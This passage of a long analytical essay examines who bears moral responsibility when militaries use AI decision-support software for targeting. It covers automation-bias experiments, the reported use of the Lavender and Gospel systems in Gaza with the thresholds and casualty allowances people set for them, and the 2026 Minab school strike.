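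The case for a responsibility gap is also weaker when a mistake is repeated. The first time a learning system makes a bizarre mistake, it may be true that nobody could have foreseen it. After that, the army using the system can find out about the mistake and has a duty to try. If it keeps using the system unchanged and the same mistake kills people again, it can no longer claim that nobody could have known. If the army still didn't know, that is probably its own fault for not investigating.

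## How operators come to treat software as the decision-maker

An army that keeps using a faulty program has to answer for it, and so do the people who act on the program's output, though they may not feel they have decided anything. The analyst in the invented strike never believed the ranking program was a person, but she could still come to treat it as the one that chose the house, through steps that each seem reasonable when she is under pressure to get to the next file.

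### From a ranking to an instruction

The program's output looks like a finding because it appears on the ministry's own screen with a rank and a score. The screen doesn't show that the score assumes steady electricity. If a colleague told the analyst that a house was a command post, he would have to explain how he knew, and she could hear any hesitation in his voice.

The analyst then stops looking for reasons to doubt the program's output. She confirms that dozens of phones were in the house every evening, but she doesn't ask what else might bring people there, though a map of the power cuts would have suggested an answer. This is automation bias, which *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) defines as relying on a decision aid more than its reliability justifies. It leads to errors of commission, when someone acts on wrong output, as she did, and errors of omission,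 when someone fails to act because the system raised no alarm. She would have made an error of omission if she had never looked for a clinic next door because the program failed to flag it.

The files arrive already ranked, and most of them look fine. Approving one takes a click, while rejecting one takes a written explanation. After some weeks, the analyst begins to feel that she is receiving instructions and passing them on. Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automated systems, coined the term "moral buffer" for the ethical distance that such a system puts between people and their acts. A moral buffer can exist without automation bias, since someone could check a file thoroughly, reach the right answer and still feel that the program had picked the house. Adding a step may not help much. A person has to act to enter the password on the Super aEgis II sentry gun,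 but he may still not feel that the decision was his.

The analyst and the commander each had a duty to hold back unless they had good grounds to believe the house was a military target. She assumed that the program had checked this, and he assumed that she had, so neither of them checked or held back. The duty still belonged to them and to the ministry that set the five-minute limit, not to the program, whether or not anyone felt it. This is a moral claim that no experiment can test, but researchers can test whether people defer to software like this and whether doing so changes how responsible they feel.

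Relying on software may have three effects, which can occur separately: the operator may make worse decisions than she would have alone, she may feel less responsible for them, and other people may blame her less. An analyst with an excellent program could make fewer mistakes but care less about the ones she made. Another might follow bad advice and feel guilty about it for years. How much other people blame either analyst depends on what they know about the program, and may be far more or less than that analyst deserves.

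Too little trust in software can also kill people. In 1988, the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin write in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Psychologists call such unjustified distrust algorithm aversion. In 2003, two accidents involving Patriot missiles killed three people after failures in the missiles' automated tracking and identification. Horowitz and Kahn partly blame an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings. Neither always trusting the computer nor always overriding it would have prevented all three incidents.

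### Experiments on deference

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested whether people would follow a robot whose advice was random. To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of children and of the devastation after a drone strike. In each of twelve rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for 650 milliseconds each, marked with a tick for enemies or a tilde for civilians. They then saw one photograph again without its symbol and had to recall which symbol it had. The robot agreed with their answer half the time and disagreed half the time, regardless of who was right. Participants could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

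| | 135 students, in a laboratory | 423 US adults, online |
|---|---|---|
| Identifications correct before the robot's opinion | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions to kill or spare reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Identifications kept when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |

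The robot had told participants that it could be wrong. Its appearance made little difference to how often they changed their minds. In the online experiment, people reversed 67.9% of their identifications when a talking humanoid disagreed, and 65.1% when the adviser was a plain machine that gave its answers in a text box. This result is relevant to targeting software, which also lacks a humanlike appearance.

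"Overtrust" may be a little harsh on the participants. Nobody told them whether their answers were right, their confidence averaged only about 55 out of 100, and the online group rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. People who believe an adviser is more capable than they are should usually take its advice. But the participants had almost no evidence for this belief. They had seen the robot perform in one practice round, and the researchers had programmed it to agree with them.

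Participants also showed some restraint, as they were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. People change their minds for other people too, and Holbrook and colleagues did not test a human adviser, so their results can't show that participants deferred to the robot because it was a machine.

Horowitz and Kahn compared how people respond to advice from a human and from an AI. They asked 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia, to tell their own side's military aircraft from an enemy's within seven or ten seconds. Participants then got advice from an adviser described as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested or still in training. They changed their answers more often for the human when the adviser was described as well tested, but more often for the AI when it was described as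 still in training. People seem to assume that a half-trained machine is better than a half-trained person, even though they don't always favor machines, and that assumption is dangerous when an army has rushed software into service.

People with some knowledge of AI were the easiest to sway. The predicted chance that someone would change an answer on AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle of the range and 16% for those with the most. People who had got every practice round wrong were also easier to sway, changing their answers on AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had got every round right. Because the AI was sometimes right, changing an answer was not always a mistake.

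Kahn and colleagues gave the same test in May 2025 to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the aircraft was enough to get the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. These percentages appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right. When only rounds with wrong advice are counted, the estimated rates are 8.3% and 18.2%, after adjusting for practice scores, age, sex, and background and trust in AI. Cadets switched their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one in training, but hardly any more or less often for a human adviser than for an AI.

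The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than deference. This figure is probably too high. Only about half the rounds included correct advice, so people would have had to reject around nine-tenths of it. The count probably includes many rounds in which they had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues warn that someone who doesn't switch answers may just be confident.

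West Point's training, which includes working with AI, may explain why the cadets did better, but the study can't prove it. The civilians took the test in 2022, before chatbots were common, and people who choose a military academy may differ from other students in ways the statistical model leaves out. The cadets were more excited about AI than the public was, but also more worried about its dangers. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is, on balance, more accurate than humans, while the public leaned the other way.

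*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that came closer to testing a moral decision than telling wing shapes apart does. In it, 62 American cadets spent three months in a simulated command centre with an assistant that helped them gather intelligence and validate targets. The assistant was a robot for 41 of them and a human for the other 21. Each cadet then faced an imaginary war with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. Saving every civilian would mean about six million deaths in total, and saving every soldier about four million.

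The cadets chose once on their own and again after their assistant recommended minimising total deaths. Twenty of the 41 with a robot assistant changed their answer (48.8%), as did ten of the 21 with a human (47.6%). The assistant then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and 28 of those 30 changed again.

Several cadets in the robot group rejected the robot as a moral adviser. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." These cadets may not have been the ones who changed their answers, but the group as a whole changed its answers about as much as the group with human advisers. Hardly anyone claimed to be following the adviser's orders. Most gave their own reasons, such as the number of deaths or the innocence of civilians, so they don't seem to have felt that they were being given instructions. The study was small enough that it could have missed a moderate difference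 between robot and human advisers. It also had no group without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers simply because they had to think about the question again.

### From the laboratory to operations

None of these participants was a serving operator or was deciding whether to kill anyone. Kahn and colleagues tested students in what they describe as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. They suggest testing non-commissioned officers and mid-career officers next. Real analysts work with colleagues, lawyers and rules of engagement. They may have hours to assess a target or, if some disputed reports from Gaza are right, only seconds.

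Automation bias could be worse in practice. The AI in these experiments was wrong about half the time, and an army would presumably notice software that unreliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who concluded that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. The aircraft test also didn't let participants make errors of omission. And participants could check the AI's answer by looking at the wing again, whereas an analyst can't check a ranking based on thousands of phone records that way.

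Operators may also do better than the participants in these experiments, who had little chance to learn where their advisers went wrong. An operator who uses the same system for months can learn where it goes wrong, provided that someone tells her how earlier strikes turned out.

### Feeling responsible and escaping blame

A person can follow bad advice and still feel fully responsible for the result, so researchers have to measure the feeling separately from the choice. Salatino, Caspar and colleagues set out to study both in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*. They had military cadets play drone operators who must decide whether to attack when enemies are present and there is a risk of collateral damage. They were also interested in the cadets' sense of agency, the feeling of being the author of one's acts. This is not quite the same as feeling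 responsible, since someone can feel clearly that he pressed the button and still think the death was someone else's fault.

Sense of agency can also fall without AI. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* compared officer cadets with civilians who disobeyed orders. The cadets had a lower sense of agency when they disobeyed, even when they did so to help someone. If working in a hierarchy already reduces soldiers' sense of agency over some acts, an experiment on software needs a comparison with a human superior who gives the same recommendation. Otherwise, the researchers might attribute an effect of military hierarchy to the software.

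The most direct evidence that people use machines to shed responsibility comes from civilians dividing money. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people who chose to involve an AI in the division gave the other person significantly less. Those who thought the AI bore more responsibility were also more likely to involve it. Generous people used it more than selfish ones did, perhaps because they would otherwise have felt worse about keeping the money. People seem to have sought out a moral buffer. But dividing money is very different from bombing a house, and an analyst usually has no say in whether to use the software. The result may tell us more about the officials who buy it, since they do have a say.

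It is even less clear whether other people go easier on an operator who followed a machine. Tossell and colleagues summarise earlier research in which people blamed humans more for harmful actions and robots more for harmful inaction, with a smaller difference when the robot seemed more human. That research compares humans who decide with robots that decide, so it doesn't cover how people judge an officer who approved a program's recommendation. *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas* notes that research on how people judge AI decisions has produced inconsistent conclusions. The public may also blame the officer too much, because she is the person they can see. For now, the idea that software lets operators escape blame is a plausible guess.

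### Systematic killing and the people who do it

Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, claim that autonomous weapons erode the moral agency of the people who kill with them. They argue against Ronald Arkin's hope that machines without anger would fight more humanely than soldiers. They accept that rage and hatred cause many atrocities, but point out that some of the worst in modern history were carried out dispassionately. In the Second Boer War, the British commander Herbert Kitchener had his troops clear the country in drives organised like a sporting shoot, and they measured success by a weekly "bag" of enemies killed, captured and wounded.

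Renic and Schwarz argue that a system like this treats everyone in a category as a target and gives individuals no chance to show that they don't belong there. It also changes the people who run it, through what they call authorization, routinization and dehumanization. Roughly, authorization means that superiors have already approved the killing, so those below them see no need to judge it. Routinization means that the work consists of small repeated tasks, with no natural moment to ask whether to go on, and dehumanization means that the victims become entries in a file. Renic and Schwarz think that autonomous weapons amplify all of this.

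In the earlier article *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, Schwarz took up the philosopher Günther Anders's idea that modern people are ashamed beside their own machines, because engineers can always improve a machine but nobody can do the same for a person. Schwarz argues that soldiers who work closely with AI will start to reason about ethics in terms of speed and optimisation, and lose their skill at reasoning about it in any other way.

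Renic and Schwarz write about autonomous weapons, but their argument extends fairly naturally to decision support, where software can also set the pace. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, Palantir-built software for combining intelligence and managing targets, to match the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with twenty people instead of more than 2,000. Unless the software does the checking that the larger staff did, each target gets less human thought.

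Some of the experimental evidence fits the claim. Holbrook and colleagues' online participants felt inferior to a robot that was guessing. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports that people who had worked with a biased AI on a non-military classification task kept making its errors after they stopped using it. But the cadets who spent three months with a robot still argued about the innocence of civilians and the duties of soldiers. About a third of all the cadets in that study became more protective of civilians, and only one became less so. This doesn't look like moral de-skilling, though three months of simulation may be too short to show the effects of years of real strikes.

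Renic and Schwarz open their article with Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who played a fairly minor part in the bombing of Hiroshima and suffered immense guilt over it. His example fits poorly with the view that systematic killing destroys moral agency, since he plainly still had his. They could reply that guilt after the bombing restrained nobody. But that reply supports a narrower claim, that such systems stop people from using their judgement at the time but leave their capacity for it intact.

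Operators would be less to blame if they had lost the ability to reflect on what they do, just as a person is less to blame if they can no longer understand a duty. If they still have the ability but don't use it, they share the blame with whoever arranged the work so that they wouldn't. The evidence so far suggests that they still have it, because people in these experiments were more reluctant to make a change that would have meant killing, and the cadets gave moral reasons when asked.

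Some critics of military AI share the confusion they warn about. Renic and Schwarz approvingly quote Thompson Chengeta's view that designing a machine to make all the critical decisions amounts to giving it responsibility for legal and ethical judgements. Johnson (2026), in *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, worries that decision-support systems may undermine human moral agency, but also suggests understanding them as "active participants" rather than passive tools. He is right that they influence decisions, but an army that delegates the task of choosing targets still has a duty to choose them well.

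The history that Renic and Schwarz rely on also gives little reason to blame machines, since Kitchener's army supplied the category, the orders and the weekly count without computers. Renic and Schwarz don't object to all military organisation, only to what they call "intensified systematization", in which classifying people and optimising their elimination become paramount. Such a system would very likely weaken restraint. It is harder to tell whether a particular targeting system fits that description, which depends largely on the thresholds, deadlines and quotas that people set for it.

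*Tools of war and virtue* treats ethical de-skilling in the military as an institutional problem. An army's moral obligations can change when it goes from a few strikes to thousands, and a single operator supervising the weapons may not see enough of the war to notice. Someone more senior has to be able to notice the change and have a reason to act on it. Kahn and colleagues make a similar point in discussing their own results. If senior officers issue standing orders to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, staff may follow bad advice without being biased, and the mistake lies with those officers.

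## How an organisation's choices come to look like the software's

Israeli intelligence officers described a similar order in *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news website +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister site, Local Call. They said that about two weeks after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the army approved the wholesale use of target lists from a program called Lavender and expected its officers to treat a name on the lists as an order.

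The army denies that it ever had such a policy. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a London defence institute, points out that nobody can fully check the claims unless the army gives access to its systems. But much of what the officers describe concerns numbers and rules that somebody had to choose, rather than software.

### Three systems and the people who use them

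The Gospel, called Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings to attack. It combines phone conversations, phone signals, satellite images and other intelligence to point analysts to places that may be linked to a militant group. According to the intelligence sources behind +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published in November 2023, its recommendations included the private homes of suspected militants. The file on each home showed how many civilians an attack would probably kill. Someone looked over each target before the attack, though a former officer said this need not take long. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the army used to create about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the AI-based "machine" it used in 2021 produced 100 a day.

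The officers said that Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that it uses a technique called positive-unlabelled learning. The army supplies data on people it already suspects of being militants, and the program searches for similar people in the rest of the population, whose status nobody has checked. It therefore has no confirmed civilians to learn from. Yossi Sariel, then head of the signals intelligence unit 8200, wrote a book about such a "target machine", in which he said that a person's score could rise if they shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changed phones every few months or moved house often. The war drove some 1.7 million people from their homes, so moving house is weak evidence that someone is a militant.

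The officers said that for junior militants on Lavender's list, the only required identity check was that the person was a man, because the army believed neither group had women in its military wing. An officer could check this by listening to the person's voice. The check could not detect a civilian man listed by mistake.

"Where's Daddy?" tracks the phones of people already on a list and sends an alert when a listed person seems to have entered a particular place, often the family home. An officer then marks the house for bombing, subject to an estimate of how many civilians are inside. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm how it works. One senior officer said mistakes often happened when a militant had given his phone to a son or brother.

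All three are decision-support systems. IEMed (2025), a Mediterranean studies yearbook, describes the output of the Gospel and Lavender as profiles of targets, which people then analyse and may strike.

### Whose word supports what

The Lavender investigation relies on accounts from six intelligence officers who served in the war and had worked with AI-generated targets. The Guardian also published their accounts in *'The Machine Did It Coldly'* (McKernan and Davies, 2024), which reported that Lavender had "at one stage" identified 37,000 potential targets. Fortune (2024) noted that +972 had shared the accounts with the Guardian, so the Guardian's report isn't a second confirmation. Yuval Abraham, the reporter on the story, explains in +972 Magazine's podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* that he wants at least three sources for a claim that depends on testimony alone.

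The officers' accounts of the timing are hard to reconcile. One said that mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two of the war, and that the army stopped mainly to save bombs. But others said that approval to rely on Lavender came about two weeks in, and that the army added everyone on its list to the tracking systems some weeks after that. The discrepancy affects any estimate of how many of the listed people the army attacked.

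In *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), published by The Guardian, Israel's military (the IDF) calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and says that it has no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether a person is one. The IDF (2024) gives a longer account on its website, updated in October 2026. It says that an analyst must independently examine any suggestion from the Gospel, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander must then decide whether to strike after weighing the expected civilian harm in that case. It also says that neither tool may be the sole basis for a target.

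Israeli officers had earlier described their tools differently. In February 2023, the head of data science at Unit 8200 gave a talk about a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". He said that his team ranked the results and set the threshold, and that people made the final decisions. Human Rights Watch thinks the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology. On 2 November 2023, an army spokesperson said that the Gospel used automatic tools to "produce targets at a fast pace". OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported that the military said it used AI to select many targets in real time. The later denials may accurately describe the written procedure, but that procedure is poor evidence of what people did in October 2023.

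The best independent check so far is Kingsley (2024), *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, for which New York Times reporters reviewed dozens of military records and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. It partly supports both accounts. Sixteen soldiers and officials described databases, including Lavender, that listed the phone numbers and home addresses of suspected militants. That sounds closer to the army's description than to a machine that scores the whole population. But three officers said that some units counted a man as a confirmed militant just because he was in Lavender. In other units, officers waited until they overheard him talking about his role in Hamas's military wing. The army answered that superiors would have overruled any analyst who relied on Lavender alone. +972's officers therefore probably described a real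 practice, but one that not every unit followed.

Reporting and research since then have added more detail than confirmation. TRT World's *How Israeli military’s AI is marking Gaza children, civilians for death*, relaying a Washington Post investigation, says soldiers used facial recognition to match photographs of people in their homes to Lavender's records. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview about their legal study of Lavender, the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock and the computer scientist Rainer Rehak describe the same score from 1 to 100, but Rehak cites journalistic investigations for the data behind it. The 2026 documentary *Naza*, which Abraham co-directed, presents soldiers' testimony. The evidence for the scale of the score, the count of 37,000 and the error rate is still mainly what +972's sources said.

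### The settings

Even if the officers are right about everything, no program chose any of the values in this table.

| Setting | Reported value | Who reportedly chose it | The army's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score needed to become a target | Not public; lower on days with too few targets | Intelligence officers, under pressure to find more targets | It has no AI that predicts who is a terrorist |
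| Accepted error rate | About 10% | "The army", after intelligence staff checked a sample | An analyst must verify every target |
| Civilian deaths allowed for a junior militant | Up to 20 from 7 October 2023; more than 10 needed special permission from 5 November | The military leadership | The rules changed but remained lawful, and officers assess each strike individually |
| Time spent reviewing a name | About 20 seconds | One officer described this as his practice, under a rule that required only a check of sex | An analyst, an intelligence officer and a commander must each decide |
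| Striking people at home | The first option for junior militants | The army widened the targets to all ranks; fairly junior officers chose whom to track | It rejects any claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people at home |

A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that on days when too few people scored high enough, his unit lowered the threshold for attack because superiors were shouting for more targets. When the army defined "Hamas operative" more broadly, Lavender began to list police officers and civil defence workers. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said its training data already included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers. If so, Lavender may have listed rescue workers as militants because its trainers had taught it to.

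The pressure may have come from Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale getirdi* summarises a later +972 report that Netanyahu, told 48 hours into the campaign that the army had struck 1,500 targets, asked why it wasn't 5,000. TRT Haber is a Turkish state broadcaster whose headline calls the Israeli army genocidal, so the claim needs better support, such as the cabinet's minutes.

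The evidence is strongest for the casualty allowance. Kingsley reports that the military leadership issued the order at 1 p.m. on 7 October, and that it let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike. In earlier wars, officers had often approved a strike only after concluding that it would hurt no civilians, and they rarely had permission to risk ten or more. A second order, the next night, allowed strikes to endanger a total of up to 500 civilians a day. Officials said the army meant this as a cap, but Michael Schmitt, a scholar at West Point, told the Times that officers could have read it as a quota. The leadership removed the cap two days later. +972's sources remembered the allowance for a junior militant as 15 or 20 civilians. B. said it fell to five for a time and rose again, but this change is not in Kingsley's chronology.

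An allowance of 20 deaths limits how many the army expects, not how many occur, and in the early weeks that estimate often came from a crude model. The army divided Gaza into 620 sectors, compared phone activity in each with its pre-war level, and usually assumed that a building had emptied as much as the area around it. On 16 November 2023, an attack on a tunnel in Gaza City hit the Malaka family's house. Sixteen relatives had lived there before the war, but others had moved in for shelter, and 52 people were inside. Two surviving brothers count at least 42 dead. The neighbourhood was largely empty, so the model's estimate for the house would have been only a handful of people.

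TRT World describes a similar calculation for 50 buildings in northern Gaza. It reports that the system "gave the green light" if phone data suggested that less than 25% of the population was still there. But a person had to decide that 25% was low enough, and that someone with a dead phone battery could count as absent.

B. said he spent 20 seconds on each name, dozens of times a day, and added nothing as a human "apart from being a stamp of approval". Nobody seems to have ordered him to take only 20 seconds, but the organisation chose to require only a check of each person's sex and to demand so many targets that officers had reason to do no more.

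The choice to attack homes made the other settings far more dangerous. According to +972's sources, the army had attacked only senior commanders this way in earlier wars, partly because it so often killed whole families. The sources said it now did this to people of every rank, mostly with unguided bombs, because officers did not want to use expensive ones on unimportant people. The army says that it chose munitions to suit each target and that most were precision-guided. Surprisingly junior people made some of the choices within this policy. One officer said he once added about 1,200 names to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. This had seemed routine to him at the time, but he told +972, "In retrospect, it seems like a serious decision I made."

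### The same deaths, described twice

If, as reported, Lavender listed 37,000 people and 10% of the listings were wrong, then about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. At the reported 20 seconds each, reviewing the whole list would take one officer about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days.

Neither result is a count of the dead. Many listed people were never attacked, and the 37,000 was a peak, since the total rose and fell with the threshold. The error rate is also softer than it looks:

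- The army reportedly checked a random sample of several hundred names. If it was 300, chance alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 7% to 13%, which would mean roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.
- A lower threshold would bring in people who resembled known militants less, so the rate was probably higher on the days when the army lowered it.
- The sample reportedly tested whether people had an "affiliation with Hamas", which is looser than membership of its military wing. If 90% of the list was right, it contained 33,300 genuine militants. +972 had earlier reported an Israeli estimate of about 30,000 Hamas members in all of Gaza. Islamic Jihad may account for the difference, or the checkers may have counted people who were not fighters as correct.
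- The 10% covers only whether the right person was on the list. It leaves out strikes that hit whoever was carrying his old phone, or a house that he had already left.

Suppose one of the 3,700 is a plumber with the same name and nickname as a Hamas fighter, the kind of mix-up the officers mentioned. An officer hears a man's voice on the plumber's phone and approves him as a target. A bomb kills him at home with his wife and four children.

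"The algorithm erred" is true of part of what happened, and it directs attention to the name-matching and to the engineers, who might reduce such errors in the next version. But it makes the six deaths sound like the result of a malfunction, and there was none. If the officers are right, the army had measured how often Lavender was wrong, judged that rate acceptable, and removed the step at which an analyst might have discovered that this man was a plumber. "The army accepted this error rate" describes the same deaths, and it directs attention to those who, unlike the program, could have had a duty to him: the people who approved the list and the institution that let them do so without a further check.

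Each approval looked reasonable to the officer making it, because nine times out of ten the man on the list was supposedly a militant. An officer who approved 40 names in a day should have expected about four of them to be wrong, but he could not tell which. The army treated such mistakes "statistically", as one source put it. Only somebody looking at the whole list could see that the policy would put thousands of wrong names on it, so the people who approved the policy for general use bear the most responsibility for it.

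Accepting some error isn't always wrong, but even Simpson and Müller would excuse it only if the risk were as low as feasible. Human Rights Watch points out that the law presumes a person is a civilian when there is doubt, and a score built on resemblance reverses that presumption. The army could also have spent more than 20 seconds on each name, despite the length of the list. Kingsley reports that hundreds of intelligence officers were searching for targets. If 200 of them had spent a full hour on every name, they would have finished in 19 ten-hour days. They had other work, and an hour might not have been enough, but a longer review was possible if the army accepted a delay of a few weeks.

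Software is even harder to blame on the army's own account. If an analyst, an intelligence officer and a commander each had to decide independently, then every wrongful strike depended on three human decisions. The two accounts differ on who was at fault. In the officers' account, it was mostly the people who made the policy. In the army's, an analyst who relied on Lavender alone was breaking the rules, and the institution's fault would be failing to notice how many analysts did so.

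Critics have sometimes helped to obscure the organisation's choices. +972's headline calls Lavender the machine "directing" the bombing, and the article attributes thousands of deaths to "the AI program's decisions", though its own evidence is about thresholds, allowances and orders. Abraham later gave a better description of his purpose, saying he wanted to show policies that implicate the chief of staff and the prime minister, rather than mistakes by individuals. The software did offer some of the officers relief. B. said of the killing that "the machine did it coldly", and that this made it easier. His account closely matches Cummings's concept of a moral buffer, although he also knew that his superiors were shouting for targets.

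### A number can be checked

B. had a better argument too. He and everyone around him had lost people on 7 October, and he trusted a statistical method more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago". A grieving analyst choosing freely might well have produced a worse list. Lebanon24's *من يختار الأهداف في غزة؟* summarises an Israel National News opinion piece in which Amy Neustein defends Lavender on similar grounds. She argues that human analysts are biased too, and that with hostages in Gaza and allies pressing for a shorter war, checking every target by hand might have pushed the army towards cruder methods. In a statement to the Washington Post, quoted by The Jerusalem Post, the army said the tools had, if anything, reduced harm to civilians and made the process more accurate.

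The argument is stronger when applied to accountability, because a threshold is a number that somebody set on a particular day, while an officer's hunch leaves nothing to inspect. An investigator can ask who lowered the threshold and what they knew about the effect. For example, because the casualty allowance was a written order, reporters could trace it to the minute and compare it with the limits in earlier wars. If commanders had left each officer to decide how many civilians were too many, the same deaths might have looked like hundreds of separate misjudgements.

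This is right about policies, but less so about individuals. A record of the threshold would show why everyone above a certain score became a target, but not why the plumber scored 83. If the model produces no explanation for its scores, nobody may be able to reconstruct that. Equal accuracy also doesn't mean equal harm when one list is much longer than another. If one in ten of the 50 targets the army used to create each year was wrong, that made five mistakes a year, and the same rate on a list of 37,000 makes 3,700.

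Whether Lavender was even as accurate as human analysts is unknown. To make good on the claim, the army would have to disclose several things, if not to the public then to a court or an independent commission with security clearance:

- the threshold on each date, with the name of whoever changed it and the reason;
- how staff drew the validation sample, at what scores, and what they counted as a correct answer;
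- the result of the same check on a list that analysts had made without the program;
- how long reviewers spent on each name, and how many names they rejected;
- the civilian deaths expected from each strike, next to the best later estimate of the actual number.

The rejection figures would do most to settle the dispute between the army and its officers. If analysts examined each listing independently, and about a tenth of the listings were wrong, the logs should show that they rejected a sizeable share. If they rejected hardly anyone except women, the officers were telling the truth. An army has good reason to hide which behaviour raises a score, because militants who knew could avoid it, but it has much less reason to hide how often its analysts reject a listing.

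### Investigations so far

No court or commission is known to have obtained those records. The most prominent case is South Africa's against Israel at the International Court of Justice, where proceedings opened on 11 January 2024. Lucy Suchman, writing for the AI Now Institute, discussed the reporting on the Gospel alongside that case, and +972 says that lawyers have used its investigations in proceedings at The Hague. But the case accuses a state of genocide, so the judges could decide it without finding out how Lavender worked or who set its threshold.

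Israel's military chief of staff appointed a panel to examine hundreds of strikes. When Kingsley reported on it in December 2024, the authorities had charged no one, and the army was known to have dismissed only two officers over the air campaign, both for a drone strike that killed foreign aid workers. TRT Haber, again relaying +972, reports that about 150 cases out of tens of thousands of attacks had been examined by August 2026, and that no senior officer had been brought to trial. None of the panel's reported work concerns the threshold, the sample or the decision to rely on the list.

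In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found what looked like operational data in the source code of the army's public evacuation website, including population figures for each of the 620 blocks and the surnames of their largest families. It notified Israel's Privacy Protection Authority, which oversees the handling of personal data but not decisions about whom to bomb.

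## How a divided targeting process left no one answering for the Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, with children inside. The United States and Israel had begun bombing Iran about an hour earlier, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). No American targeting error this century has killed more children. The US military has examined this strike far more closely than the Israeli army is known to have examined Lavender, but has not published its findings. The fullest account is a Bloomberg investigation, carried by the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*. Officials who worked on the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg anonymously that small failures had accumulated. At nearly every step, people could assume that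 someone else had checked the building.

Counts of the dead differ, even among Iranian sources. In March, Iranian officials said that at least 175 people died, most of them children, according to The New York Times (2026). By July, Iranian state media were reporting 168 children and 14 teachers dead, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). In November, Iran's Press TV gave a total of 168 dead, including 123 children, according to Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), so the earlier figure for children seems to have been repeated as the total.

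Other counts are lower. The United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran put the toll at 156 or more, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), and Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. The Iranian agency Mehr News reported a breakdown from the Republican congressman Thomas Massie: at least 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents trying to get their children out, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a teacher's unborn child. That adds up to 156. A total in the 150s or 160s, with a little over 120 children, now looks most likely.

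### An old label on a school

The school stood on land that was once part of a Revolutionary Guard navy base. Satellite pictures reviewed by The New York Times show that a fence went up between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building came down, three public entrances opened, a sports field was marked out on the asphalt and the walls were painted blue and pink. Bloomberg found that the dividing walls and new entrances were apparently complete by 2017. A picture from 2018 shows a football pitch and the rows where pupils lined up for assembly. These images were sold commercially, so it was possible to learn what the building had become without secret intelligence.

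One American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, which informs targeting. The analyst may have assumed that the note would be passed on to the database, or may have had no way to send it there. Either way, the Pentagon's own analyst had noticed the changes, but the Pentagon had not made sure that the people choosing targets would hear about them. Nobody has publicly identified the office that should have connected the two systems.

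The Defense Intelligence Agency, which helps develop targets for the US military, therefore still listed the building as military. It passed that label to Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters running the war. The agency could have discovered the mistake from a recent picture, but The New York Times reports that the agency had historically concentrated more on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than on Iran's navy.

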